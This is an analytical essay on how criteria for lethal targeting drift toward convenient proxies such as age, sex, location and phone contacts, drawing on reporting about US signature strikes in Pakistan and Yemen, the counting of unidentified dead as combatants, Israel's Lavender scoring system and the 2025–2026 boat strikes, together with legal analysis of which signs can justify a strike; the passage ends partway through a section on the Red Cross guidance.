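# How criteria for lethal targeting drift toward convenient proxies when classification is automated

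## Targets, signs and proxies: what the terms mean

Lethal targeting is the process by which an armed force decides whom or what to attack. Under the law of armed conflict, whether a person who wears no uniform may be attacked depends on what he is doing or what job he does for an armed group. Both are hard to determine from the air. A drone crew watching a man on a road can see his build, his gait, who is with him, and where he stops and for how long. Intercepted signals may also show which phone he carries and which numbers it calls. But before firing, the crew has to know whether he belongs to the fighting part of an enemy force or is taking part in the fighting at that moment. Armed forces infer this from signs. Over time, the signs they use can drift away from what they were supposed to indicate. Militaries now use software for some of the sorting, which raises the question of how much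 the software adds to the drift.

The gap can be wide. In February 2010, US forces with helicopter gunships and a Predator drone attacked a convoy in Afghanistan that they took to be Taliban, killing at least 15 unarmed civilians. The Predator crew recognised them as civilians only after the strike, and remarked that there had been "no way to tell" from where they were. In *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a study from the US research institute RAND, Davis, McNerney and Greenberg place the attack among strikes on people suspected only because of their behaviour. In such strikes, they write, the attacker sometimes cannot be certain that the targets are hostile at all.

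### What the attacker has to know

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from fighters and to direct attacks only at military targets. Regular armies identify each other's soldiers mainly by their uniforms. A soldier is a lawful target whatever his function, even if he is a cook, unless he is medical or religious staff, has surrendered, or is out of action through wounds or capture.

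Lawful targets are harder to identify in an armed group without uniforms. The most detailed guide is *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), which sets out the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) after five years of meetings with legal experts. It is not binding law. On Melzer's reading, a person can lose protection from attack in two ways.

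One way a person can lose civilian status is through membership in an armed group. This requires a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves fighting, preparing attacks or commanding them, and the person stops being a civilian only for as long as he holds that role. The group's recruiters, financiers and propagandists remain civilians even if they matter a great deal to the group, as do people who only smuggle or make its weapons away from any particular operation.

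The other is direct participation in hostilities. Treaty law protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and Melzer sets out three conditions that an act must meet to count as direct participation. The act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects. The harm must follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part. The person must be acting in support of one side and to the detriment of the other. Preparing for a specific act and travelling to and from it count as part of the act, and the civilian regains protection afterwards.

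Melzer gives the example of a civilian in a restaurant who uses a radio or mobile phone to pass tactical targeting information to an attacking air force. That person is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. Someone at the next table phoning his brother is not, but the two could look the same in overhead footage or in a list of calls without their content.

Melzer accepts that a fighting role can be inferred from signs such as a uniform, certain weapons, or repeated participation that points to a standing function. But membership cannot rest on "abstract affiliation, family ties, or other criteria prone to error, arbitrariness or abuse", and whatever criteria an armed force adopts must separate fighters from civilians reliably. Reliability matters more in planned attacks than in return fire, because a planned attack depends entirely on knowing the target's role. As the experts at the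 ICRC's meetings pointed out, troops responding to an attack have to go by what people in front of them are doing, whereas a force with solid intelligence about a man's role can strike him while he is doing nothing hostile.

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), states broadly accept such a presumption but disagree about how much doubt triggers it. One party to the treaty applies the presumption only where "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the facts. Another state weighs the remaining doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The United States never joined the treaty, and an earlier edition of its military manual rejected the rule, but in 2023 the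 Department of Defense revised the manual to describe a legal duty to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military target. Melzer argues that an attacker needs as much certainty as the circumstances reasonably allow, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do, which is less certainty than a criminal trial requires.

None of these formulas is expressed as a number, which makes them awkward to apply once software starts to produce numbers. Lawyers also dispute whether particular signs can ever meet the standard. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's approach to direct participation with the US manual's.

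### Personality strikes and signature strikes

A personality strike targets a named person whose identity the attacker has established. One killed the American-born preacher Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011. A signature strike targets unidentified people, chosen because their behaviour or other observable features match a pattern the attacker associates with militants. The name apparently comes from the intelligence "signatures" used to select targets, according to ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen*. The legal scholar Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, classed the vast majority of US drone attacks as signature strikes.

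A strike's type, signature or personality, does not determine whether it is blind or safe. In June 2015 a US signature strike in Yemen killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the leader of al-Qaeda's branch there, although the attackers did not know he was among the targets. That January, a strike on a compound in Pakistan had killed four suspected al-Qaeda members and two Western hostages. Intelligence officers had "high confidence" that al-Qaeda was using the compound, as Davis and colleagues record, but that confidence did not extend to everyone inside.

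Knowing a person's name does not settle whether attacking him is lawful. An attacker may know exactly who a man is and have only thin evidence that he fights for anyone. Software that scores a whole population blurs the line between personality strikes and signature strikes because it can start with named people and then infer from patterns that they belong to an armed group. The resulting strike is documented like a personality strike, even though it relies on the same kind of reasoning as a signature strike.

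### Proxies, scores and errors

A targeting criterion is the condition that a person or place must meet before being attacked. A proxy is an observable feature used in place of a condition that nobody can observe directly. Using a proxy is not improper in itself. A uniform is an excellent proxy because armies issue uniforms to mark membership. "Military-age male", meaning a man or older boy whom an observer judges to be of fighting age, is a very poor one because it fits a large share of the people in any town. The term describes someone's appearance and is not a legal status.

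A classifier is a procedure, usually software, that sorts cases into categories or scores how likely each is to belong to one. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, follows a fictional man through such a system. An army rates the residents of an enemy town from 1 to 10 by how likely they are to belong to the opposing force. Christo, aged 30, has written two Facebook posts that the software classifies as possible support for that force. About 30 percent of his Facebook connections belong to it. He has called its members six times in two weeks, and cameras have tracked him near one of its bases three times. The threshold is the score that a case must reach, or in some systems exceed, for the software to treat it as a match. Here it is seven, and Christo scores seven. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some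 of it and confirms the result.

Nothing in that list is an act of fighting. A shopkeeper who lived near the base and sold to its soldiers might have much the same record. Later in the story, object-recognition software labels four people loading trucks as military-age males from their size and gait, so the label is a proxy based on another proxy.

Four terms describe how well a classifier does, and a very small example is enough to keep them apart. Suppose that a village has 100 adults, of whom 5 are fighters. The base rate, the share of the whole population that belongs to the category, is 5 percent. The classifier flags 10 people, and 4 of them really are fighters. Precision is the share of flagged cases that truly belong:

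precision = true positives ÷ all flagged cases = 4 ÷ 10 = 40 percent

The false positive rate, by contrast, is the share of true non-members whom the classifier wrongly flags, here 6 of the 95 civilians, or about 6 percent. An official could truthfully report that the system wrongly flags only about 6 percent of civilians, even though six of the ten people on the list are civilians. The two figures can differ much more when the people sought are even rarer, as in the US National Security Agency's SKYNET experiment with phone records from Pakistan.

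Moving the threshold changes both the number of fighters the list misses and its precision. If the army lowers the threshold until the list includes the fifth fighter, the list might grow to 25 names. It would then miss no fighters, but its precision would halve, to 5 in 25.

The fourth term is ground truth, the best available independent knowledge of what each case really was. The number of fighters is given in the invented village, but in a war somebody has to find it out, and nobody can calculate precision without ground truth.

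### Where drift can occur

Proxy drift occurs when the feature, definition, threshold or record in use moves away over time from the condition it was meant to track. It can occur in five places.

- **The definition of the target:** officials widen the class of people or places that they regard as open to attack.
- **The sign used:** a feature that is easy to collect, such as phone contact, replaces one closer to the condition, such as carrying a weapon into a fight.
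- **The threshold:** the scores keep their meaning, but a lower one is now enough.
- **The record of outcomes:** officials enter the unidentified dead as enemies, so that errors vanish from the evidence about how well the method works.
- **The age of the data:** a phone changes hands or a building changes its use, and the entry in the database stays as it was.

*Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, contains an example of the fourth kind of drift, a false record. It quotes a New York Times report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence cleared them after their deaths. Only the first three kinds of drift change who goes on the list at the moment of decision. A false record works more slowly, by persuading the people who run the system that the list was good.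 Data can go stale without anyone making a decision.

### Software that recommends and weapons that attack

Much of the public argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, define as systems that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. Such weapons have existed for decades, including the Israeli Harpy, which homes in on radar transmitters. Still, the category's boundaries are unclear, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means. Governments met at the United Nations in November 2026 to discuss rules for these weapons but left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

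A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks targets while a person formally decides. Israel's Lavender, which scores individuals using phone, messaging and social-media data and changes of residence, is one example. Rules written only for autonomous weapons would not cover it, because Israel maintains that a person approves every attack. How much that approval protects anyone depends on what the reviewer can see. A reviewer who sees only the proxies behind the score can check that the software combined them correctly, but has little means of checking whether they indicate a fighter. Wood and colleagues also worry that a recommendation lets people offload the weightiest part of the decision and predisposes them to accept the machine's choice.

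### The kinds of evidence

Governments disclose little about this. Davis and colleagues found that official documentation of US drone policy amounted to a few speeches, that the operations were highly classified, and that public reporting was "at best, very incomplete". Outsiders learn about it mainly from four kinds of source.

Leaked slides and internal studies come closest to an insider's account, and they often contain figures that no government would publish. Their main weakness is missing context. A briefing slide shows what one office told its audience on one occasion, and it may describe a trial or a proposal that was never used to decide a strike.

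Anonymous testimony adds detail about how people used a system from day to day. Nearly everything public about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, as Wood and colleagues note. Readers cannot check who the analysts were or how much of the system each one saw, and a source may have reasons to shift blame towards a machine or a commander.

Official rules are authentic and public, but they record only what is supposed to happen, and they change. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and the Trump administration ended it in 2025. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel also described to Allam broader target categories and a lower level of authorisation for lethal force.

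Outside casualty counts provide a check on what governments report about their own strikes. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) shows the need for one, finding that the US military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. Some recorders also sort the dead into civilians and combatants, which is harder than counting them. For recorders who use legal categories, Every Casualty's *Combatant status* explains the ICRC's concept of continuous combat function. These recorders must establish what role a dead person held in an armed group, usually without access to the intelligence behind the strike. Neighbours and relatives may not know, or may have good reason not to say.

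## Signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen

In November 2002 a CIA drone over Yemen destroyed a car carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner in the al-Qaeda cell that bombed the American warship USS Cole. A National Security Agency analyst who had listened to tapes of al-Harithi's voice for years had just recognised him on an intercepted call, giving the driver directions. The strike also killed five other men, including an American citizen whom the CIA had not known was there. An unnamed US official later said "we wouldn't have fired" if the women in the group had not taken a second car. The CFR article on signature strikes, which recounts the attack, calls it the first signature strike. That is a loose use of the term, since the attackers had a named target and had recognised his voice. But the other five died because they were men in his car, and within ten years the United States was attacking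 groups of men without knowing of any named target among them.

### From a list of names to patterns of life

*CIA drones have broader list of targets* (Cloud, 2010) reported that until 2008 the CIA could in most cases kill only people whose names were on an approved list. In Pakistan, the US and Pakistani governments also had to agree to each strike, which they rarely did in time. Lawfare quotes an account by the reporter Joby Warrick in which a former US official recalls that Pakistan usually said no, said it was thinking about it, or asked "where did the target go?" Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, complained to the White House that the agency was "at zero for '07".

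President George W. Bush's national security advisers loosened the rules at a series of meetings early in 2008. Operators no longer had to confirm a suspected leader's identity before attacking. They could strike a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. *Shift in Pakistan Could Curtail Attacks on Terrorist Suspects* (2008), a New York Times report reprinted in the student newspaper The Tech, quotes an official who called the new options "a Chinese menu". A summary of the same report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn mentions unstated pressure to capture or kill Osama bin Laden before Bush left office.

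In July Bush granted the CIA's request on Pakistani consent, and that summer he again loosened the standard for who could be hit. Nobody has published the new rule. An unnamed official in his administration, quoted by CFR, gave the best-known description: they had "got down to a sort of 'reasonable man' standard", and "if it seemed reasonable, you could hit it". A court applies the reasonable man test to someone else's decision after the event, but here the people choosing the target also judged, in secret, what was reasonable. The phrase also indicates how convinced a crew had to be, but not what it had to see. Somebody could check how often convoys of a certain description turned out to carry leaders, but there is no comparable check on what seemed reasonable.

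The CIA relied on what officials called "pattern of life" analysis instead of names. Analysts used drone footage and other intelligence to follow people and places over time. Officials told Cloud that this tracking was detailed enough to watch for the routine arrival of particular vehicles. The same officials said the new rules had turned a narrow effort against top leaders into a large campaign in which few militants were off limits. Attacks increased from a few dozen a year to several a week. IRE's *CIA drones target unnamed suspects in Pakistan* (2010), a summary of Cloud's report, adds that the US acknowledged killing more than 500 people since 2008. For the vast majority, the CIA had no name or only fragmentary information.

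*CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes* (Engel and Windrem, 2013) cites a former senior intelligence official who said that up to half of the strikes in Pakistan were signature strikes at the height of the programme, in 2009 and 2010. Heller put the share much higher. Part of the gap may arise because Heller's figure counts people and the official's counts strikes. A missile aimed at a named man can kill six unidentified companions, so unknown men could make up most of the dead even if only half of the strikes targeted them.

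### What Obama learned in his first week

President Barack Obama inherited this authority, apparently without knowing about it. The fullest account is in Daniel Klaidman's book *Kill or Capture*, excerpted in Newsweek. On 23 January 2009, three days into his presidency, Hayden told Obama about a strike planned for that day on senior al-Qaeda and Taliban commanders, and Obama raised no objection. The missile hit the wrong compound and killed a tribal elder from a pro-government peace committee and four members of his family, including two of his children.

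At a tense meeting the next day, the president first heard about signature strikes. Steve Kappes, the CIA's deputy director, explained that the agency could see "a lot of military-age males down there", men associated with terrorist activity, without always knowing who they were. "That's not good enough for me," Obama said. Klaidman reconstructed the scene from participants' memories, so the wording is approximate. In the magazine, Kappes says the CIA doesn't "always" know who the men are, while in the book, as excerpted in Zenko's *Daniel Klaidman's Revelations*, he says "necessarily".

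CFR concludes that Obama had authorised signature strikes without realising it. Klaidman's story supports a slightly narrower claim, because Hayden had described the strike of 23 January as an attack on commanders, and the practice came up in the argument about what had gone wrong. Obama then let the practice continue, but only the CIA's director, or the deputy in the director's absence, could now order a strike, and the White House kept the right to withdraw the authority later. Neither change affected which signs were enough to justify a strike. In October 2009 the next director, Leon Panetta, made ten requests of Obama and got them all, including more drones and larger "target boxes", the areas of Pakistan in which the CIA could operate.

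### The signs

The government has never published its list of signatures. ProPublica collected examples from Pakistan that officials, mostly anonymous, gave to reporters. The table lists some of them, with the kind of thing observed for each.

| Reported | Sign | Described by | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | A convoy resembling those of leaders on the run | US and Pakistani officials | Appearance |
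| October 2009 | A training camp | Leaked US diplomatic cable | Place and activity |
| May 2010 | Unknown people assembling a car bomb | Officials | An act |
| February 2011 | Travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound | US officials | Place |
| September 2011 | Consorting with known militants | High-level US official | Company |
| March 2012 | Large groups of armed men | Senior US intelligence official | Weapons |
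| April 2012 | Armed militants in trucks heading for the war in Afghanistan | Administration officials | Weapons and direction of travel |
| November 2012 | Being "a male between the ages of 20 and 40" | Cameron Munter, former ambassador to Pakistan | Age and sex |
| January 2013 | Armed men getting into pickup trucks and making for the Afghan border, or training | Dennis Blair, former director of national intelligence | Weapons and activity |

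These are the dates on which the examples reached the press, and the CIA may have used any of the signs years earlier. In date order, the criteria do not become steadily looser. Blair's description from 2013 is closer to fighting than the compound visits of 2011. Munter's description is hardly a rule. Common Dreams (2013) quotes him as saying, immediately after giving it, that one man's combatant was another man's "chump who went to a meeting". He had also complained to colleagues about the strikes while he was ambassador.

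In early 2008, a convoy mattered because it might be carrying a leader. By 2012, according to Miller (2012), the CIA could hit armed men in a truck on their way to Afghanistan even with no indication that an al-Qaeda operative or any senior figure was present. The target had widened from commanders to foot soldiers, so a sign meant for identifying commanders was now used to identify a much more common kind of person.

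Some of the signs were also indirect. Assembling a car bomb is part of an attack, but visiting a compound or keeping company with militants may instead reflect trade, kinship or fear. Weapons were a weak sign in that part of Pakistan because, as Landay (2013) pointed out in *Obama's drone war kills 'others,' not just al Qaida leaders*, militants and ordinary tribesmen dress alike and carrying a gun is an old Pashtun custom. Landay also found apparent signature strikes on vehicles in classified records, some only days after surveillance had shown the vehicles visiting the sites of earlier drone attacks. Treating such visits as a sign is partly circular, because each strike creates a new suspicious place, and its visitors presumably include relatives and rescuers.

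State Department officials complained to the White House that the criteria for signature strikes were too lax. The joke was that the CIA would take "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a training camp. Sceptics said that men loading fertiliser on to a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers. These criticisms appear in Becker and Shane (2012), *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will*, a New York Times report based on interviews with three dozen current and former advisers to Obama.

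Besides using video, analysts compared an unknown person's movements, meetings, phone calls and emails with those of known militants, according to Engel and Windrem. A computer can make these comparisons for far more people than an analyst can follow on a screen. But the president and his advisers, not software, made the 2008 decisions that made such matches sufficient for a strike.

Knowing a target's name did not always prevent misidentification. In February 2010 CIA operators watched a funeral in North Waziristan, where they expected Badruddin Haqqani, the second-in-command of an Afghan insurgent network. They picked out a man whom the mourners greeted often and with deference, and killed him in his car afterwards. He was Haqqani's younger brother Mohammad. Friends called him a religious student with no part in terrorism, while the intelligence report that Landay saw described him as an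 active member of the network, though not a leader. This was nominally a personality strike, but the operators identified their target by how mourners treated him, and a brother would receive much the same respect at a family funeral.

### Disruption strikes in Yemen

The first strike in Yemen under Obama, in December 2009, killed its intended target and two neighbouring families, and left behind cluster bombs that later killed more people. Military and intelligence commanders wanted to use signature strikes in Yemen as well as in Pakistan, but Obama at first overruled them. The CIA and Joint Special Operations Command asked again in 2011. The White House refused because it worried about being drawn into a domestic conflict and about Yemeni informants directing American missiles at their own enemies, as Entous, Gorman and Barnes (2012) reported in the Wall Street Journal.

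In April 2012 Obama agreed to the new strikes in Yemen, which were called terrorist attack disruption strikes, or TADS. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch had seized territory in the south, and the White House feared that the Yemeni army would collapse.

Officials insisted that the rules in Yemen were tighter than in Pakistan. They told Miller that a strike on unidentified people required a clear indication that an al-Qaeda leader was present or that somebody was plotting against Americans. One defence official called the arrangement "signature lite". The officials who spoke to Entous and colleagues described a broader rule, under which unnamed lower-level fighters also qualified if their activities were significant enough to treat them as high-value targets. "You don't necessarily need to know the guy's name," one said, so long as you knew what he had been doing. The term "high-value target", which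 had meant a person on a list, could now apply to an unidentified person because of his behaviour.

A senior Yemeni intelligence official told the same reporters that every Yemeni is armed, and asked how the Americans could then tell suspected militants from armed Yemenis.

CFR held that the only known change to signature strikes was their new name, and quoted Klaidman's explanation that the old term had become "pejorative". Government agencies had asked Klaidman not to print the new name because it was classified. CFR's verdict seems too harsh, since officials had described real restrictions to two newspapers. But experts told ProPublica that some strikes in Yemen appeared to hit local militants, whom the rules were supposed to exclude. One of the first men killed under the new authority was Mohammed Saeed al-Umda, an alleged commander. Gregory Johnsen, a Yemen specialist at Princeton, doubted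 that he was high-ranking.

### Counting the dead

In May 2012, Becker and Shane reported a rule that in effect counted dead military-age males as combatants unless explicit intelligence later cleared them. Several administration officials told them that Obama had embraced the rule, which became the most disputed detail of the campaign. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in a report now archived by Airwars, understood it to date from the Bush administration. A year later, sources told Engel and Windrem that the CIA counted a dead man as a combatant unless a preponderance of the evidence showed that he was a civilian. The two accounts give different standards of proof, but in both the dead man is presumed to be a combatant, whereas Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

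Counterterrorism officials defended the method as simple logic, saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good". One said that al-Qaeda was paranoid and insular, and that innocent neighbours did not hitch rides to the border in trucks full of guns and bombs. That argument is fair for people in such a truck, but much weaker for people in a house, on a market road or at a meeting. Some officials outside the CIA were troubled enough to take the matter to the White House. One of them called the method "guilt by association" and said, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

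Suppose a missile kills ten people: a known commander, two men identified as fighters from intercepts, five men nobody can identify, a woman and a child. Under the counting rule, the strike killed eight combatants and two civilians, so 20 percent of the dead were civilians. Someone who recorded the unidentified men as unknown would count three combatants, two civilians and five unknown, which puts the civilian share anywhere between 20 and 70 percent. Someone applying the rule reports the lowest share the evidence allows as the result. If the woman and child had been elsewhere, the count would have shown no civilian deaths.

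The rule's correction depends on someone finding evidence in places that American investigators could rarely visit. If no one finds any, the dead are still counted as combatants. The strikes' recorded precision is therefore weak evidence that the signs reliably identified combatants. In the example, the recorded precision would be 80 percent even if all five unidentified men were farmers.

The counting method could also affect the decision to fire. Early in his presidency Obama asked to decide personally on any strike for which the CIA lacked "near certainty" of killing no civilians. Becker and Shane cite the counting method as one reason this directive changed the programme so little. They do not say that analysts applied the assumption before strikes as well as after them. If analysts did, a compound that seemed to hold only men would have passed the test almost automatically.

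### The leaked intelligence records

Officials used these counts in public. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in a 2011 speech that a year of strikes had killed no noncombatants. A senior official later put civilian deaths in Pakistan under Obama in the "single digits" and said that those whose independent counts ran to scores or hundreds had unwittingly relied on militants' propaganda.

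In April 2013 the McClatchy newspapers published Landay's analysis of top-secret US intelligence reports, which covered most of the drone strikes in Pakistan in 2006–2008 and 2010–2011. The most detailed figures are for the 12 months to September 2011, when the reports list 95 strikes and up to 482 dead. The CIA had "assessed" at least 265 of the dead as Afghan, Pakistani or unknown extremists rather than senior al-Qaeda leaders. According to the news accounts Landay used, drones killed six top al-Qaeda leaders in those months, about 1 percent of the total. Forty-three of the strikes hit groups other than al-Qaeda. At least 15 were against the Haqqani network or places where its fighters were present, before Washington had listed the network as a terrorist group. The reports record one civilian death.

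Engel and Windrem, at NBC News, reviewed classified records for an overlapping period, from September 2010 to October 2011. The records describe 114 strikes and about 600 deaths, again including only one civilian, the wife or girlfriend of an al-Qaeda leader. In 26 of the strikes, which accounted for about a quarter of the deaths, the CIA identified the dead only as "other militants", a label it used when it could not tell which group they belonged to. For some strikes, it also could not tell how many people had died. One entry gives seven to ten dead and another 20 to 22, yet the CIA recorded no doubt that all of them were combatants.

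The entry with 20 to 22 dead is for a strike on 17 March 2011, which a former US official described as a signature strike. American officials said the group was heavily armed and behaved like al-Qaeda-linked militants. Villagers and Pakistani officials said it was a jirga, a community meeting, where local men were negotiating with a few militants over mining rights, and that 38 non-combatants died. A human rights advocate who had interviewed villagers, and who was generally sceptical of Pakistani claims of mass civilian deaths, backed their account. Militants were present in both accounts, so the signature may have correctly identified them but misclassified most of the people around them.

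The Associated Press had asked villagers about ten strikes, including this one, and they said that about 70 percent of the dead were militants. That conflicts with the claims of the campaign's harshest critics, but it is also very far from the official figure of one civilian in 600. Ten strikes are too few to give a rate for the whole campaign, particularly when a single strike accounts for so many of the civilian dead. Still, the official figure would be wrong if the villagers were right about only a few people.

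### The official replies and the case for hitting groups

In April 2012, Brennan said the government authorised an operation against a specific individual only with "a high degree of confidence" that he was the terrorist it was pursuing. Asked about signature strikes, he replied that he had been speaking about strikes on individuals. When Landay asked the White House about the records, spokeswoman Caitlin Hayden said Brennan's speech was broad enough to cover people outside al-Qaeda and the Afghan Taliban. In her published reply, she did not dispute the figures.

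In May 2013, the White House addressed the counting rule more directly when it released its policy standards for using force outside war zones. According to the passage quoted in Woods (2013), "males of military age may be non-combatants", and the government does not deem all such men in the vicinity of a target to be combatants. Ben Emmerson, the UN investigator on drone strikes, said that this disposed of a myth. The policy statement is clear, but it does not specify how much evidence is needed to classify an unidentified man as a combatant, and it did not correct any earlier count. At a briefing the same week, a senior official said that people present at al-Qaeda facilities were at times "subject to the lethal action that we take", which still treats location as a sign of combatant status.

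The press reported in 2013 that the government had curtailed signature strikes, but they did not end. Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013) noted that the new guidelines did not necessarily rule them out. When asked whether the rules prohibited them, an official talked instead about the need to protect troops in Afghanistan until the end of 2014. The strike that killed al-Wuhayshi in Yemen came in 2015.

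There are serious military arguments for attacking groups whose members nobody can name. At the meeting in January 2009, Hayden told Obama that attacking groups killed more militants than attacking individuals, and that militants who were afraid to gather would find it harder to train or plot. A former military official claimed that the CIA killed most of the people on its list without knowing they were there. A third argument was that the strikes protected American soldiers, because armed men driving from Pakistan to Afghanistan were going to fight them. Blair added that troops in battle constantly shoot at people they cannot identify, and that a drone crew knows more about its target than an artillery spotter does.

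Defenders of signature strikes have a point about names. An army may shell a column of uniformed soldiers without knowing who any of them is, but it has to know that they are soldiers. A drone crew might well know something equivalent about armed men in trucks on the way to a battle, provided the analysts are right about the destination. It is much less likely to know this about guests at a compound. Blair's comparison with troops under fire is weaker, because somebody has just shot at those troops, while a crew watching a meeting from the air has no such evidence and usually has more time. Finding listed men among the dead shows that some of the groups were the right ones, but not who the others were.

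If strikes deter militants from gathering, as Hayden argues, weddings, funerals and jirgas will make up a larger share of the gatherings visible to drones. A gathering would then become a less accurate sign of militants each year, even if no one changed the rule. Hayden does not seem to have raised this problem.

### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

Since 2 September 2025 the US military has attacked boats that it says carry drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the eastern Pacific. The Trump administration says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it has designated as terrorist organisations. After the fourth strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave three grounds for it (Navy Times, 2025): intelligence had confirmed "without a doubt" that the vessel was trafficking narcotics, the people aboard were "narco-terrorists", and they were on a known trafficking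 route.

The military did not know who all of those people were. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee, told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon officials admitted this in a classified briefing in October 2025. They said they did "not need to positively identify individuals" aboard, only to show a connection to a designated group or an affiliate. By then the Pentagon had acknowledged 14 strikes and 61 deaths, according to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*. Jacobs opposes the campaign, and the admission comes from her account of a closed meeting, but it is consistent with what the military has published since.

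The reasoning behind the boat strikes resembles that of the Pakistan strikes, but it widens the definition of a target as well as the signs used to identify one. In Pakistan, the signs were supposed to show that a man was a fighter. In the boat strikes, they are supposed to show that a boat is linked to a trafficking group, and the administration then treats the people aboard as enemy fighters because it has designated the group. Jacobs and many lawyers reject that last step, arguing that there is no armed conflict with the cartels. If they are right, even someone correctly identified as a smuggler would not be a lawful target.

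The Pentagon's records have the same tendency as the CIA's. In December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said that 21 strikes had killed "82 narco-terrorists" and that military and civilian lawyers throughout the chain of command had approved the operations, according to Columbia Gorge News. But *Pentagon Provides Update on Operation Southern Spear* (Olay, 2025), the department's article that day, called the dead "suspected" narco-terrorists.

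Some relatives say the dead were fishermen. The families of two Trinidadian men have sued, saying the men were on their way home from farm work in Venezuela. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike have also sued. They say a drone destroyed their boat and badly burned two of them, and that US officers then had the fishermen locked up in a Salvadoran prison for two weeks.

The campaign continues, although more slowly since August 2026. A strike in the Caribbean on 30 November killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). It was the 73rd strike the military has disclosed, and the Associated Press counts at least 246 dead in total (cited in Inquisitr, 2026, *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat*). US Southern Command, which directs the strikes, cited "confirmed intelligence" and an established trafficking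 route. It called the six "narco-terrorists" but did not give their names or nationalities or say whether the boat carried drugs.

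## Whether observable signs can lawfully justify a strike

The signs that officials described to reporters range from assembling a car bomb to being a man between 20 and 40. In his 2013 article "One Hell of a Killing Machine", Heller assesses each sign against the law of armed conflict. He asks whether the behaviour, if it really occurred, would make the person a lawful target, and whether there was enough evidence that it occurred. A strike is lawful only if both conditions are met, as Heller explained in a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013). Better cameras and software can improve the evidence, but they cannot make someone a lawful target if the behaviour they detect is not legal grounds for a strike.

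Heller identified at least 14 signatures in use. On the legal question alone, he found five always adequate, four never adequate and five dependent on further facts. The table follows the summary in Connolly's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Relationship Between Targeted Killing, American Exceptionalism, and Kriegsraison* (2019).

| Heller's verdict | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Adequate | Planning attacks; transporting weapons; handling explosives; an al-Qaeda compound; an al-Qaeda training camp |
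| Dependent on further facts | Operating a training camp; training to join al-Qaeda; armed men travelling towards fighting; "facilitating" terrorist activity; rest areas |
| Never adequate | Military-age males; consorting with known militants; armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls; a "suspicious" compound in such an area |

Transporting weapons can lawfully justify a strike because the weapons and the truck are themselves military objectives. Heller treats the driver's death as permissible collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to someone who is not the target. Connolly objects that under the Red Cross guidance, a driver counts as taking part in hostilities only if the delivery is an integral part of a specific operation. The two positions are compatible because a civilian driver does not make the cargo immune from attack. The attacker does, however, have to weigh the driver's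 death against the military value of destroying the cargo.

The remaining question is whether the truck contains weapons at all. In the attack on the Afghan convoy in February 2010, the Predator crew mistook cylindrical objects for rifles and adolescents for military-age males. When the travellers prayed, the crew took it as a Taliban habit, saying "seriously, that's what they do". The blog *Geographical Imaginations* draws these details from the US military's own investigation. An armed convoy on its way to attack troops would have been a lawful target, but this convoy was not one.

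Consorting with known militants does not justify a strike either, but for a different reason. A man's visits and calls may show beyond doubt that he sympathises or collaborates with an armed group, but Heller points out that neither sympathy nor collaboration makes him a lawful target. Confirming either through more surveillance would therefore not justify killing him.

According to Heller, armed men in trucks are never an adequate basis for a strike if they are simply driving through territory that al-Qaeda controls, but they may be if they are travelling towards fighting. An attacker who has evidence that they are going there for a specific hostile purpose need not wait for them to arrive. The trucks may look identical from above in either case, so the justification for a strike depends on evidence of their destination and purpose.

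Heller had to rely on press accounts and may have read too much into one of them. In a blog post, Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012), he treated the reported rule for counting dead military-age males as a definition of who could be attacked, and set it beside a quotation from William Calley, the officer whose orders led to the My Lai massacre. Nobody has shown that the counting rule was also used to select targets, although Munter's remark suggests it was. Heller's objection to using age and sex as a sign is hard to fault, since they do not show what a person does.

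### The Red Cross guidance and its critics

Several of these verdicts depend on who counts as a fighter, which treaties, state practice and court decisions had left open. The ICRC adopted Melzer's guidance in February 2009 to settle the question. Under it, an attacker needs evidence that a person either has a lasting fighting role, called a "continuous combat function", or is directly participating in hostilities at the time.

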